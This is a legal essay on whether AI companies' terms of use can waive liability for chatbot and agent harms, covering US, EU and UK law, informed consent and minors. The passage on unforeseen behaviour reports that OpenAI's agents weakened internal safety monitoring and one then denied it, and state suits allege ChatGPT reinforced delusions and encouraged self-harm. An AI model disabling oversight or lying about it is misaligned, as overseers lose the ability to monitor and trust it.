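Unconscionability is a more general rule that lets a judge refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term. It covers services as well as products, but the outcome is harder to predict.

The best-known case concerned Ora Williams, who bought household goods on instalments from a Washington furniture store. The contract spread her payments across all her purchases, so she owned none of them until she had paid for everything. In 1962 the store sold her a $515 stereo, knowing that she lived on $218 a month. When she fell behind, it tried to take back everything she had bought since 1957. A federal appeal court held in 1965 that a contract could be unenforceable if one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the other. The court sent the case back for a trial judge to apply that test.

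California courts can refuse to enforce a contract term if both the way the contract was made and the term itself are unfair. The more unfair one is, the less unfair the other needs to be. In 2010 a California appeal court applied this test to a tour company's form after a climber, Jason Lhotka, died of altitude sickness on Kilimanjaro. The form sent disputes to arbitration and limited recovery to the cost of the trip, and the company had told its customers that other operators' terms were no different. The court refused to enforce the arbitration clause.

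A cap of $100 or a year's fees looks very similar to the climbing company's cap, and an AI company's lawyers would have trouble explaining how it reflects the value of an injury. They could more easily argue that users have a choice, since ChatGPT users can opt out of arbitration, but the opt-out does not cover the cap.

### Is a chatbot a product?

The strongest American protections apply only to products, so an AI company has a reason to say that it sells a service. In 2008 a California appeal court held that a gym member hurt on an exercise machine could not sue the gym under strict product liability, because members mainly pay for fitness services. A member whose wrist is broken when a machine's cable snaps might still sue the manufacturer, whatever she signed at the gym.

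The Restatement defines a product as tangible property and other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a judge had to apply this definition to an AI companion. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google.

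In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Orlando, let most of Garcia's suit proceed. She held that the app was a product for the claims about design defects, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations. Other judges are free to reject this early ruling, which no appeal court had reviewed when the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. The ChatGPT suits that California has coordinated before a single judge could produce a more influential answer.

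Conway's distinction reflects an older problem about books. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms to eat. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book. But the court accepted that aeronautical charts are products, since pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one too.

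A chatbot that gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine resembles both the book and the chart. A general answer about a drug is like a page in a book, while an app that reads a label and calculates how many tablets to take is much more like a chart. An injured user's safest claim is about design, such as a failure to test the app on dosing questions. A claim that one sentence was false is more vulnerable to the argument that protected the mushroom book's publisher, although the company, unlike a publisher, built the system that wrote the sentence for that particular reader.

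### The European rules from 9 December 2026

EU lawmakers have settled much of this by statute. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product even when a business supplies it free of charge, so it can cover a free chatbot. It excludes free and open-source software that nobody developed or supplied commercially. Its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024).

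Article 15 deals with waivers directly. Neither a contract nor a national law may limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person under the directive. The people it protects are individuals, not companies, and it covers three kinds of harm:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
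- the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally.

If the agent was defective, the woman whose family photographs it deleted would therefore have a claim that no terms of use could take away. So would someone whose defective companion chatbot caused a diagnosable psychological illness. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer even if another company built it. A bank that put its name on someone else's chatbot could be liable as a manufacturer in Europe, though it might be only a deployer in American terms.

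The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its presentation, foreseeable uses, ability to keep learning and the needs of its intended users. A disclaimer can influence those expectations, but according to the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

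Claimants who cannot see inside the model would struggle to prove their case, so those with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes a defect. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

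Under Article 13, a court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage, but another party's contribution does not reduce what the company owes the victim. Suppose a European user's heater fire causes a €100,000 loss. A court attributes 50 percent of the blame to the chatbot company, 30 percent to the user for leaving the heater on after smelling burning, and 20 percent to a careless electrician. The user could recover €70,000 from the company, which could then pursue the electrician under national law. An American-style waiver would not change this, because accepting the terms did not contribute to the fire.

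Two gaps could help AI companies. The first is the preamble's statement that information is not a product, which raises the mushroom problem again. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that bad advice in a column did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A company could compare a chatbot's answers to that column, while a claimant would reply that the software itself malfunctioned.

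The second is the development-risk defence, which protects a company that can prove scientific knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. AI companies might use it for behaviour that nobody could have predicted. The directive counts knowledge from the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so a company that keeps updating a chatbot cannot rely only on what experts knew at launch. Finland will exclude this defence altogether, while Germany keeps it for most products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

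The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date EU officials corrected in May. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting them into national law. Twelve other countries had drafts ready, and there was no known progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, covering apps, cloud services and AI systems. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the first court decisions to show when a software fault justifies compensation.

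Austria had published only a draft, whose consultation closed on 12 November, and its parliament still had no government bill on 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A delay matters because a directive binds governments, and individuals normally cannot enforce it directly against a company. The older national laws already forbid contractual exclusions, but lawyers dispute whether those laws cover standalone software. Courts must interpret the laws in line with the directive as far as their wording allows.

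### Unfair terms in the EU and the UK

The EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive can help consumers whose claims fall outside product law. It covers services as well as goods, and consumers are not bound by unfair terms that they did not individually negotiate. Its list of terms that may be unfair includes those excluding or limiting liability for a consumer's death or injury. The list is only a guide, but some countries have gone further. Germany's civil code, for example, bans standard terms that exclude liability for negligently injuring someone.

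In Britain, a business cannot use a contract or a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 imposed this ban, and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 now contains it for dealings between businesses and consumers. Under the 2015 Act, exclusions of liability for other losses must be fair. Because the ban concerns negligence, an injured chatbot user does not have to show that the chatbot is a product to rely on it.

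Under both Acts, a person's agreement to a term excluding a business's liability for negligence, or knowledge of it, is not enough to show that they voluntarily accepted the risk. A British court would therefore give the words "at your sole risk" very little weight if an AI company's negligence had caused an injury. The company would need other evidence that the user had accepted the risk.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 adds strict liability for defective products and forbids companies to exclude it. Its definition of a product refers to goods and electricity, so it is unclear whether the Act covers online software. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, announced a review of the Act. Northern Ireland has to adopt the new EU directive by 9 December even though it is outside the EU, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

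### Lost money and business customers

A contract that gives a company almost no protection after an injury can protect it well when a customer loses money on a bad investment. American tort law usually does not compensate purely financial losses from a product that fails to work, so customers have to rely on their contract, which contains the liability caps and disclaimers. The EU product directive does not cover such losses either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes customers bear losses from an AI agent, and explains that the directive would not change this.

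The table assumes that an AI company was at fault or its software was defective, and that its terms try to exclude all liability.

| Loss | United States | EU, under the new directive | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suffers burns | Exclusion fails against a product claim, but may defeat a negligence claim | Exclusion fails | Exclusion fails if the company was negligent |
| Fire damages the user's home | Uncertain, since section 18 covers only harm to people | Exclusion fails | Exclusion of negligence must be fair |
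| An agent deletes family photographs | Exclusion often holds | Exclusion fails | Exclusion must be fair |
| An agent wastes a consumer's savings | Exclusion often holds unless it is unconscionable | Exclusion must be fair under the 1993 directive | Exclusion must be fair |
| A business loses sales | Exclusion usually holds | National law decides | A standard-form exclusion must be reasonable |

There are good reasons to treat businesses differently from consumers. They can negotiate, insure and compare suppliers, and a small company that sells an AI tool for $50 a month could not survive paying for every sale a large customer lost. But business customers cannot always look after themselves. In 1982 a California appeal court refused to enforce the exclusions in a manufacturer's contract with a farming company, whose tomatoes had spoiled because its new sorting equipment was unsuitable. In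 2025 the state's highest court held that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury, even between two companies.

### Laws written for AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. They can still argue causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, and nothing in the law's text invalidates a waiver.

The trade groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet opposed the bill as premature and bad for innovation. TechNet also warned that it risked making companies strictly liable for any harm someone linked to AI, and would invite frivolous suits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, answered that the bill did not change the basis of liability, and that it removed a theoretical defence that no one appeared to have used in California and that would probably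 have failed. The committee was right about strict liability, but its answer also suggests that the law will change few results, and companies can still argue that the user was at fault.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from using contracts to waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm caused by AI systems. It would also treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would largely end the argument over whether they are products or services. Congress has not passed the bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

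The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model state law from three American advocacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). It classes chatbots as products and makes a provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. That is stricter than ordinary product liability because the user would not have to prove a defect. The strongest objection to the bill is that a provider could be liable for an accurate answer about exercise if the user followed it and tore a muscle. Requiring proof of a defect would answer that objection.

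Although strict, the model bill has no clause on waivers, and it preserves every defence under existing law. Its definition of consent excludes accepting general terms, but that definition matters only for the bill's data rules. Courts would probably refuse to enforce a waiver against an ordinary product claim for physical injury. A company could still argue that a waiver defeats the bill's broader liability, which covers injuries even when the product has no defect. A sentence stating that this liability cannot be waived would close the gap.

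In Europe, the dispute is about whether the new product rules are enough. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk et al., 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act, parts of which were not yet in force.

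The AI Act does not compensate people, which weakens Kokalari's argument. It sets safety duties and penalties, and a breach can help a claimant prove a defect under the product directive, but a person who loses savings through a faulty agent needs some other claim. Van Sparrentak's example is also weaker than it sounds, because the new product rules cover physical injuries and house fires. The better argument for a further law is that those rules leave out harms such as financial loss and discrimination. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, so the industry does not oppose every such proposal.

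### The state did not click "Continue"

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misleads consumers about its safety. Iowa's attorney general accused the company of hurting children and lying to the public, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and would keep improving them. Florida's attorney general had sued in June.

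A user's waiver does not bind these states because they never agreed to it and are enforcing consumer protection laws in their own right. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2002, when it held that an employee's arbitration agreement with Waffle House did not stop a federal agency from suing the company over his dismissal and seeking compensation for him.

The states can also ask for things that no injured user is likely to win. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want limits on developing self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. State cases can be so large that the $100 cap in a user's contract is irrelevant. In August, Meta agreed to new safety measures and an $18 billion settlement of claims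 by nearly every state about harm to young people on social media.

OpenAI's disclaimers may still help it as evidence when a state alleges that it deceived the public, since they warn that ChatGPT makes mistakes. But a general warning about mistakes does little to rebut the allegation that OpenAI failed to disclose a known risk of reinforcing delusions.

Public enforcement may also fail to compensate individuals. A state may collect the money it wins as penalties or spend it on programmes instead of paying victims, and it can settle without asking any particular user.

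## Can users know enough about an AI system to consent to its risks?

The states' cases do not depend on what any particular user knew, but an injured person's own claim may. To use the traditional defence, a company must prove that the injured user knew of the danger and appreciated how serious it was. A waiver is poor evidence of either, because contract law often holds people to terms they have never read.

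### What courts expected people to know about electricity

Stein traced the knowledge requirement through earlier technologies that the public didn't understand well, and electricity is probably the closest comparison with AI. In 1895 California's highest court refused to blame a hotel worker for touching exposed wires, because he had no education in the dangers of electricity, "a dangerous force, and one not generally understood". Montana's high court held in 1909 that a carpenter had not assumed the risk of a shock, since he was not an electrician. Ten years later, North Carolina's high court held that a man who had worked with electric wires for over a decade had assumed the risk.

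Courts have continued to give weight to training. They rejected the defence against a first-time skier and a novice on a mechanical bull, but an Ohio court accepted it in 2006 against a worker trained to operate a moulding robot. The experience also has to match the danger. In 2014 a federal court in Minnesota considered the case of an experienced mechanic injured by a flame from drilling into a farm machine, and held that his knowledge of the general risk of welding was not enough.

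Stein argues that courts become more willing to allow the defence as a technology and its risks become familiar, but her examples are mixed. Georgia's highest court sided with railways in almost 60 percent of passenger injury cases between 1865 and 1880, but she gives no earlier figure for comparison. Her trampoline example suggests the opposite. In 1963 a New York court held that someone who attempted a forward flip had assumed the risk, but as injuries increased, courts took the danger more seriously, insurance became more expensive, and standards for design, maintenance and warning labels became stricter. When a danger becomes widely known, manufacturers learn of it too, and courts may then expect more of them.

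To consent to an AI system's risks, users need to know what can go wrong, how often and how badly, but they do not need to understand the engineering. Doctors prescribed many effective drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked, and patients could still learn about the side effects. A model's opacity therefore does not by itself make consent impossible.

Opacity makes the dangers of an AI system harder to learn. Stein points out that a curious car owner could look under the bonnet, whereas a user cannot inspect the data that trained a model, and its developers often can't say what rules it has learned. Someone who understands brakes can predict that worn pads will be dangerous on a road he has never driven. The driver whose Tesla hit a lorry while on Autopilot could not have used similar reasoning to predict that the system would fail to recognise a white trailer against a bright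 sky. Users who can't reason from the mechanism must rely on the record of past failures, most of which the company holds.

Ordinary users also face several separate obstacles to informed consent, and fixing one would not remove the others. They do not read the terms, the terms describe no particular risk, the product changes after they agree, and developers cannot predict everything it will do.

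### Unread terms

The best evidence on whether people read terms comes from tracking their browsing. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Even that probably overstates how many people read the terms. In a 2009 version of the study, which used data from January 2007, Bakos and colleagues counted anyone who kept the licence open for more than one second as a reader. They also excluded companies that made customers agree to the licence at checkout, so the results cover only sites where reading was optional.

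*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018) tested what people do when they cannot avoid seeing the terms. The study asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, and participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Ninety-three percent agreed, and 98 percent missed clauses that let the network share their data with the National Security Agency and employers, and that took a first-born child as payment. People signing up for a medical chatbot might be more careful, but they would have to be far more careful to know what they were agreeing to.

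Fine print can still affect people after something goes wrong. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) described a man who takes out a car loan after a salesman promises it has no fees. The contract, which he does not read, adds $2.99 to every payment. Of 57 people without legal training, 84 percent thought a court would probably make him pay the fees, compared with 51 percent of 57 law students and graduates. Both groups generally thought making him pay would be unfair.

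A second experiment asked 100 people what they would do in a similar position. The salesman told the same lie in both versions, but the contract disclosed the fee in only one. With disclosure, 73 percent would just pay and 10 percent would turn to the law. Without it, 15 percent would just pay and 57 percent would turn to the law.

People might fight harder over a serious injury than over a hypothetical $2.99 fee. But Furth-Matzkin and Sommers also cite a 1997 study in which legally doubtful disclaimers of injury liability made people reluctant to bring good claims. An AI company can therefore benefit from a waiver that no court would enforce, because some injured users will read it afterwards, blame themselves and never consult a lawyer.

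### Terms that name no particular risk

Someone who did read an AI company's terms would learn that the output may be wrong and that they should check it, but not whether the chatbot gets one medicine dose in ten wrong or one in 100,000, or which doses it is most likely to get wrong. Medicine leaflets in Europe, by contrast, list side effects by how often they occur.

A warning that covers every possible error gives the user no reason to be more careful about one answer than another. Under the reasoning in the Minnesota case, such a warning should not be enough for the traditional defence either.

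### A product that changes after people agree

Unlike an electrician's knowledge of a wire, a user's knowledge of a chatbot can go out of date overnight. The six companies that Pandit and colleagues compared promise 30 days' notice of changes to their terms, but they can change the services themselves without notice. Users would therefore be warned about a new arbitration clause but may get no warning that a model has become worse at arithmetic.

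Updates often make a product safer, but when an update adds a risk, users cannot consent to it if the company does not tell them. If OpenAI did relax ChatGPT's instructions on self-harm, as the Raines allege, their son could not have learned of the change from the phrase "at your sole risk."

### Behaviour that developers did not foresee

Some risks are unknown to the company as well. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* (2026) reported that the company had no satisfying explanation. If OpenAI could not explain this after investigating, its customers could hardly have known about it beforehand.

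People can knowingly accept that something unforeseen may happen, as volunteers in drug trials do under rules that ordinary users don't have. That is different from knowing about a particular danger, or from not being told of one the company had already found. Stein cites the concussion litigation against the National Football League, where players could answer the assumption-of-risk defence by arguing that the league had withheld what it knew about long-term harm. After October, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that similar conduct by a customer's agent was unforeseeable, or that the customer knew about it unless the company had told them.

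### What a doctor has to tell a patient

Medicine has dealt with a similar imbalance of knowledge for decades. The leading American case is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old with back pain, had spinal surgery and became paralysed after falling from his hospital bed. His surgeon, William Spence, had not told him that the operation carried about a 1 percent risk of paralysis.

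The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a doctor must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider important in deciding on treatment. Other courts ask what doctors in the same field would normally disclose. For AI, a standard based on industry custom would let companies justify vague warnings by pointing to each other's.

A patient must also show that the missing information would have changed their decision. Under *Canterbury*, a court asks whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would have refused the treatment if properly informed. The patient's own testimony is a poor guide, because almost anyone whose operation went badly will say they would have refused it.

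Informed consent does not excuse careless treatment. Stein cites a 2008 federal decision holding that a patient who accepts the ordinary surgical complications of an experimental technology can still sue for negligence and design defects. An AI company that borrowed the medical model would therefore be protected only from liability for the risks that remained after it had taken proper care, which is much less protection than it now claims in its terms of use.

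### Stein's proposal

Stein would bring two parts of this law into assumption of risk: the duty to disclose, which a company would have to meet before it could use the defence, and the objective standard, on which she bases her reasonable-person test for users without special knowledge. She accepts that the comparison is imperfect, since a doctor owes a patient a duty of loyalty and must discuss alternatives, while nobody expects a seller to recommend its competitors. But she points out that Illinois already requires companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting data such as fingerprints, partly because its legislators thought the technology's full consequences were unknown.

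The disclosure half is a good idea, because it puts the cost of explaining a danger on the party that has the test results.

The objective half is harder to defend because it reverses the purpose of the rule in medicine. In *Canterbury*, the reasonable-patient test decides what the doctor should have disclosed and whether disclosure would have changed the decision. It does not let a court treat an uninformed patient as informed, but Stein's version could let a court treat an ordinary user that way. If a judge decided that reasonable people read warnings, a company could publish a long warning that almost everyone skips, then rely on knowledge the injured person never had.

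Maryland offers a more limited version, although its case law is not entirely consistent. Its courts have applied an objective standard to open and obvious dangers, such as visible snow and ice, but have looked at what the plaintiff actually knew about hidden ones. The risk that a chatbot will sometimes make mistakes is becoming an obvious danger. Its tendency to misread creased prescription labels is closer to a hidden one, so a court should look for proof that the user knew about it.

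### A disclosure that might work

Take the prescription app that misreads labels. A useful disclosure for it might look like this, with invented figures:

> This app reads photographs of prescription labels. In October 2026 we tested it on 10,000 labels. It gave the wrong number of tablets for 12 of them, about one in 830. Three of those errors would have at least doubled the dose. Most happened with creased labels. Before you take a tablet, compare our answer with the label. If they differ, do not ask the app to decide, but call your pharmacist. These figures are for version 4.1. If we change the model, we will test it again and show you the new figures. The app may also fail in ways our tests did not find. You keep your right to compensation if we were careless or the app was defective.

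The disclosure states how likely errors are, how bad they can be, and when they are most likely. It also advises the user to call a pharmacist, which replaces the doctor's discussion of alternatives. The last line separates accepting a danger from giving up a legal claim, two things that the phrase "at your sole risk" combines.

Informing users about the risks of a general-purpose chatbot is much harder, because no single error rate covers recipes, tax and chest pain. A company could test the areas where mistakes do the most damage and show the relevant figures when a conversation reaches one of them, which a ski resort's form cannot do. The figures would be rough, because test questions will never match real ones exactly, but a user would still learn far more from a rough dosing error rate than from current terms.

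### Would anybody read it?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider would probably say that users cannot know enough to consent. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they reviewed the evidence that people ignore disclosures and argued that laws requiring more disclosure are useless. One of their examples is informed consent in medicine, where they say "nearly nobody" with prostate cancer tries to work out his chances under each main treatment.

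Direct evidence supports their view. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* analysed software shoppers' browsing and found that making a licence more prominent had little effect on how many people read it. Those who read it were equally likely to buy however one-sided it was. In the NameDrop experiment, people who refused the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed. Reading may put some people off, or suspicious people may just read more.

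Ayres and Schwartz (2013), in *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, suggest directing people's limited attention to the terms that would unpleasantly surprise them. They surveyed Facebook users and found that users could correctly judge many terms they had not read, but that a few terms were worse than they expected. Ayres and Schwartz would presume those few terms unenforceable unless the company gave them special prominence.

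The same method would suit AI risks. A company could ask its users what they think the product gets wrong, compare the answers with its test results, and warn only about the differences. Many users may already expect a chatbot to get a date wrong, but fewer may expect it to reassure them when they have correctly spotted a dangerous answer. Users are more likely to pay attention to a short warning about that than to a page covering every risk.

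Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is strongest when the law treats disclosure as a goal in itself, and weaker when disclosure is only something a company must do to earn a defence. If nobody reads the warning, the company fails to prove what the user knew and must pay damages. It could reduce that risk by asking the user a question about the danger before unlocking the feature and recording the answer. But this argument holds only if courts ask what the user actually understood. Under an objective standard, the unread warning would count against the user, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider would be right that more disclosure can leave people worse off.

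### Does regular use teach the risks?

Stein suggests that people may learn AI's dangers without reading anything, through experience, other users' stories and trusted organisations that certify products. Public awareness of AI is already growing. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 48 percent had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 percent in December 2022, while only 3 percent had heard nothing. The question did not measure whether respondents knew how AI fails.

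People can learn about common, easily noticed errors from experience, but experience is a poor way to learn about rare ones. Suppose the prescription app makes errors at the rates in the draft disclosure, and a user scans 100 labels a year. Over that year, she has about an 89 percent chance of encountering no errors and a 97 percent chance of encountering none that double her dose. By the end of the year she will probably trust the app more than she did at the start, without having learned anything about the most important danger, a doubled dose.

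Many AI errors also go unnoticed. A skier who falls on a mogul knows it immediately, but someone who gets a plausible wrong answer about a pension rule may not find out for years, if ever. What users learn about a system may also stop being true when the company updates the model.

Regular use can sometimes teach a user enough to consent. Riehl, the journalist in the Georgia defamation suit, knew that ChatGPT made things up and had the real document to check. A lawyer who has repeatedly caught a chatbot inventing court decisions, and then files its next draft unchecked, knows the danger about as well as the North Carolina electrician knew the danger of his wires. If the court fines her, she has a weak claim against the chatbot's maker. But her client, who loses the case, may never have known that she used a chatbot.

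## Whose claims does a user's consent leave untouched?

That client has not agreed to anything, since a contract normally binds only the people who made it. Consent also counts for less when it comes from a child or someone in a mental crisis. But each of these protections has exceptions, some of which help AI companies a good deal.

### Children who click "agree"

A person under 18 can usually cancel a contract, either before turning 18 or soon afterwards. The main exception is a contract for necessaries such as food. Cancelling undoes the whole contract, so a teenager who cancels a chatbot's terms is no longer bound by the waiver, the damage cap or the arbitration clause. The company can still argue that the teenager knowingly took a risk, but courts consider a child's age when deciding what the child understood.

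Under New York law, a child cannot cancel a contract and keep its benefits, according to the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz. In a suit against the gaming platform Roblox, a federal judge held that a girl had not effectively cancelled its terms while she was still using it, according to National Law Review. The judge also thought it fair to hold her to arbitration because her parents, whom the terms did bind, had created and supervised the accounts. Having to stop using a service in order to cancel its terms would be harsh for a teenager who has come to depend on a companion chatbot.

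Courts also disagree about who decides whether a child has cancelled a contract. In 2025 a federal judge in San Diego sent that question to an arbitrator for six of seven children who had played the video game Fortnite, according to Courthouse News' *Minor 'Fortnite' players can't dodge arbitration over privacy claims* (2025). Another California federal court did the same for a child who had written to a company cancelling "all contracts", according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025). In 2024 a state appeal court had ruled that a court should decide, in a case against the game maker Electronic Arts. That seems fairer, since the arbitrator's authority comes from the contract the child has cancelled.

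Some claims can go to court despite an arbitration clause. In November 2025 a California state judge refused to make a boy arbitrate his claim that a sexual predator had targeted him on Roblox. The judge relied on a recent federal law against forced arbitration of sexual assault and harassment claims, and held that the law also applies outside the workplace (Field (2025), in *Roblox Can't Get Teen Grooming Suit Arbitrated*). Lawyers for teenagers who had sexualised conversations with a chatbot may try the same argument, although a chatbot is probably not the kind of predator Congress had in mind.

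### When a parent signs

A company can try to avoid the child's right to cancel by getting a parent to sign. Andrew Hojnowski's mother signed a release for a New Jersey skate park a month before he broke his thigh bone there at age 12. His parents say an aggressive skateboarder forced him off a ramp. They had already complained about that skateboarder to the park's operator, Vans.

In *Andrew Hojnowski v. Vans Skate Park*, New Jersey's highest court held that a parent cannot release a child's future claims against a commercial recreation business (Zazzali, 2006). The state already required a judge or a statute to approve any settlement a parent made after an injury, and the court saw no reason to protect children less before one. Like Vermont's judges in the skiing case, it also thought the loss should fall on the party better able to prevent it. Two justices dissented on the release, arguing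 that parents should be able to agree to reasonable terms that would bind an adult. All seven justices let the mother commit her son to arbitration, because that changed only where he could bring his claim.

The Supreme Court of Florida also refused to enforce a parent's release after 14-year-old Christopher Jones died riding an all-terrain vehicle at a motor park. His father had signed the form. His mother did not know that he was riding, or that he had broken a rib on the same jump a month earlier. In 2005, the court had ruled that a parent's agreement to arbitrate did bind the estate of a boy killed by hyenas on safari. But in *Scott Corey Kirton v. Jordan Fields* (Quince, 2008), the court held that a parent's authority to choose a child's activities does not extend to excusing a company's negligence.

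Florida's legislature partly reversed this in 2010. *2025 Florida Statutes* (Florida Senate, 2025) allows a parent to release a commercial provider only from inherent risks, meaning those that remain even when the provider takes due care. The form must include a prescribed warning in capitals at least five points larger than the rest of the text. If it does, the court presumes that the injury came from an inherent risk, and the family needs clear and convincing evidence to show otherwise. A provider can therefore still escape liability for carelessness when the family cannot find out what went wrong.

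Ohio law protects organisers more. Seven-year-old Bryan Zivich broke three ribs and his collarbone when an unanchored football goal fell on him after practice. In *Zivich v. Mentor Soccer Club, Inc.* (1998), the Ohio Supreme Court enforced the release his mother had signed because volunteers ran the club and might stop if they risked their own savings. One national youth soccer organisation paid only 19 of its 400,000 staff. The court compared the mother's decision to consenting to a child's medical treatment. It also rejected the claim of Bryan's father, who had signed nothing, because he had accepted the benefits of the agreement.

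An AI company with paid staff and insurance cannot plausibly use the argument about volunteers. But *Ohio Appellate decision upholds the use of a release for a minor* (Recreation Law, 2012) describes how an Ohio appeal court extended the rule to a cheerleading business that year, and Maryland's highest court enforced a parent's release in favour of a warehouse club in 2013. In these states, an AI company with a release signed by a parent might have a defence to a negligence claim, but AI companies usually have no such release. OpenAI's requirement that users under 18 have a parent's permission is not a release, and a teenager can ignore it without the parent knowing.

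### The Texas suit against Character.AI

A.F. was one of two Texas parents whose families sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over harm to their children. MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025) reported that Google and the founders asked the court in March 2025 to send the claims to arbitration under Character.AI's terms, even though the parents had not signed them. Judge Roy Payne agreed in April and gave his reasons orally, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025).

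On 1 October one of the families told the court it had won a partial award from the arbitrator. Three weeks later a magistrate judge lifted the stay on one child's negligence and strict liability claims because the arbitrator had found that the arbitration clause did not cover them, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

The outcome was surprising because the clause covered "all disputes or claims" between the user and the company. The win was also narrow. The arbitrator's reading does not bind other courts or arbitrators, and the family had spent six months finding out where it could sue. Because the arbitrator found that the claims fell outside the clause, he or she did not decide whether a child who accepts a companion chatbot's terms can cancel them afterwards.

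No court went on to answer that question. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with families in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. They disclosed no terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Three months earlier Character.AI had announced a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18. If its age checks work, the ban protects the company from future claims by children far better than any contract could.

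The dispute will come up again in other cases. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Users in mental crisis

Adults can cancel a contract if mental illness kept them from understanding what they were agreeing to. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, they can also cancel if they understood the agreement but their illness kept them from acting reasonably, and the other side had reason to know this. An online company ordinarily knows nothing about a new customer's state of mind, so this second rule would seldom help.

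After months of conversation, a chatbot company may know much more about a user than it did when he signed up. The family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texas graduate student who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI had accumulated extensive data about his suicidal thoughts, according to McGuireWoods (2025). That knowledge is more useful for proving carelessness than for cancelling the contract, because the contract's validity depends on the user's condition on the day he agreed. Someone who signed up in good health and became ill a year later has made a valid contract. But companies also change their terms and treat continued use as acceptance, so a user may "agree" again during a crisis that the company's own logs record.

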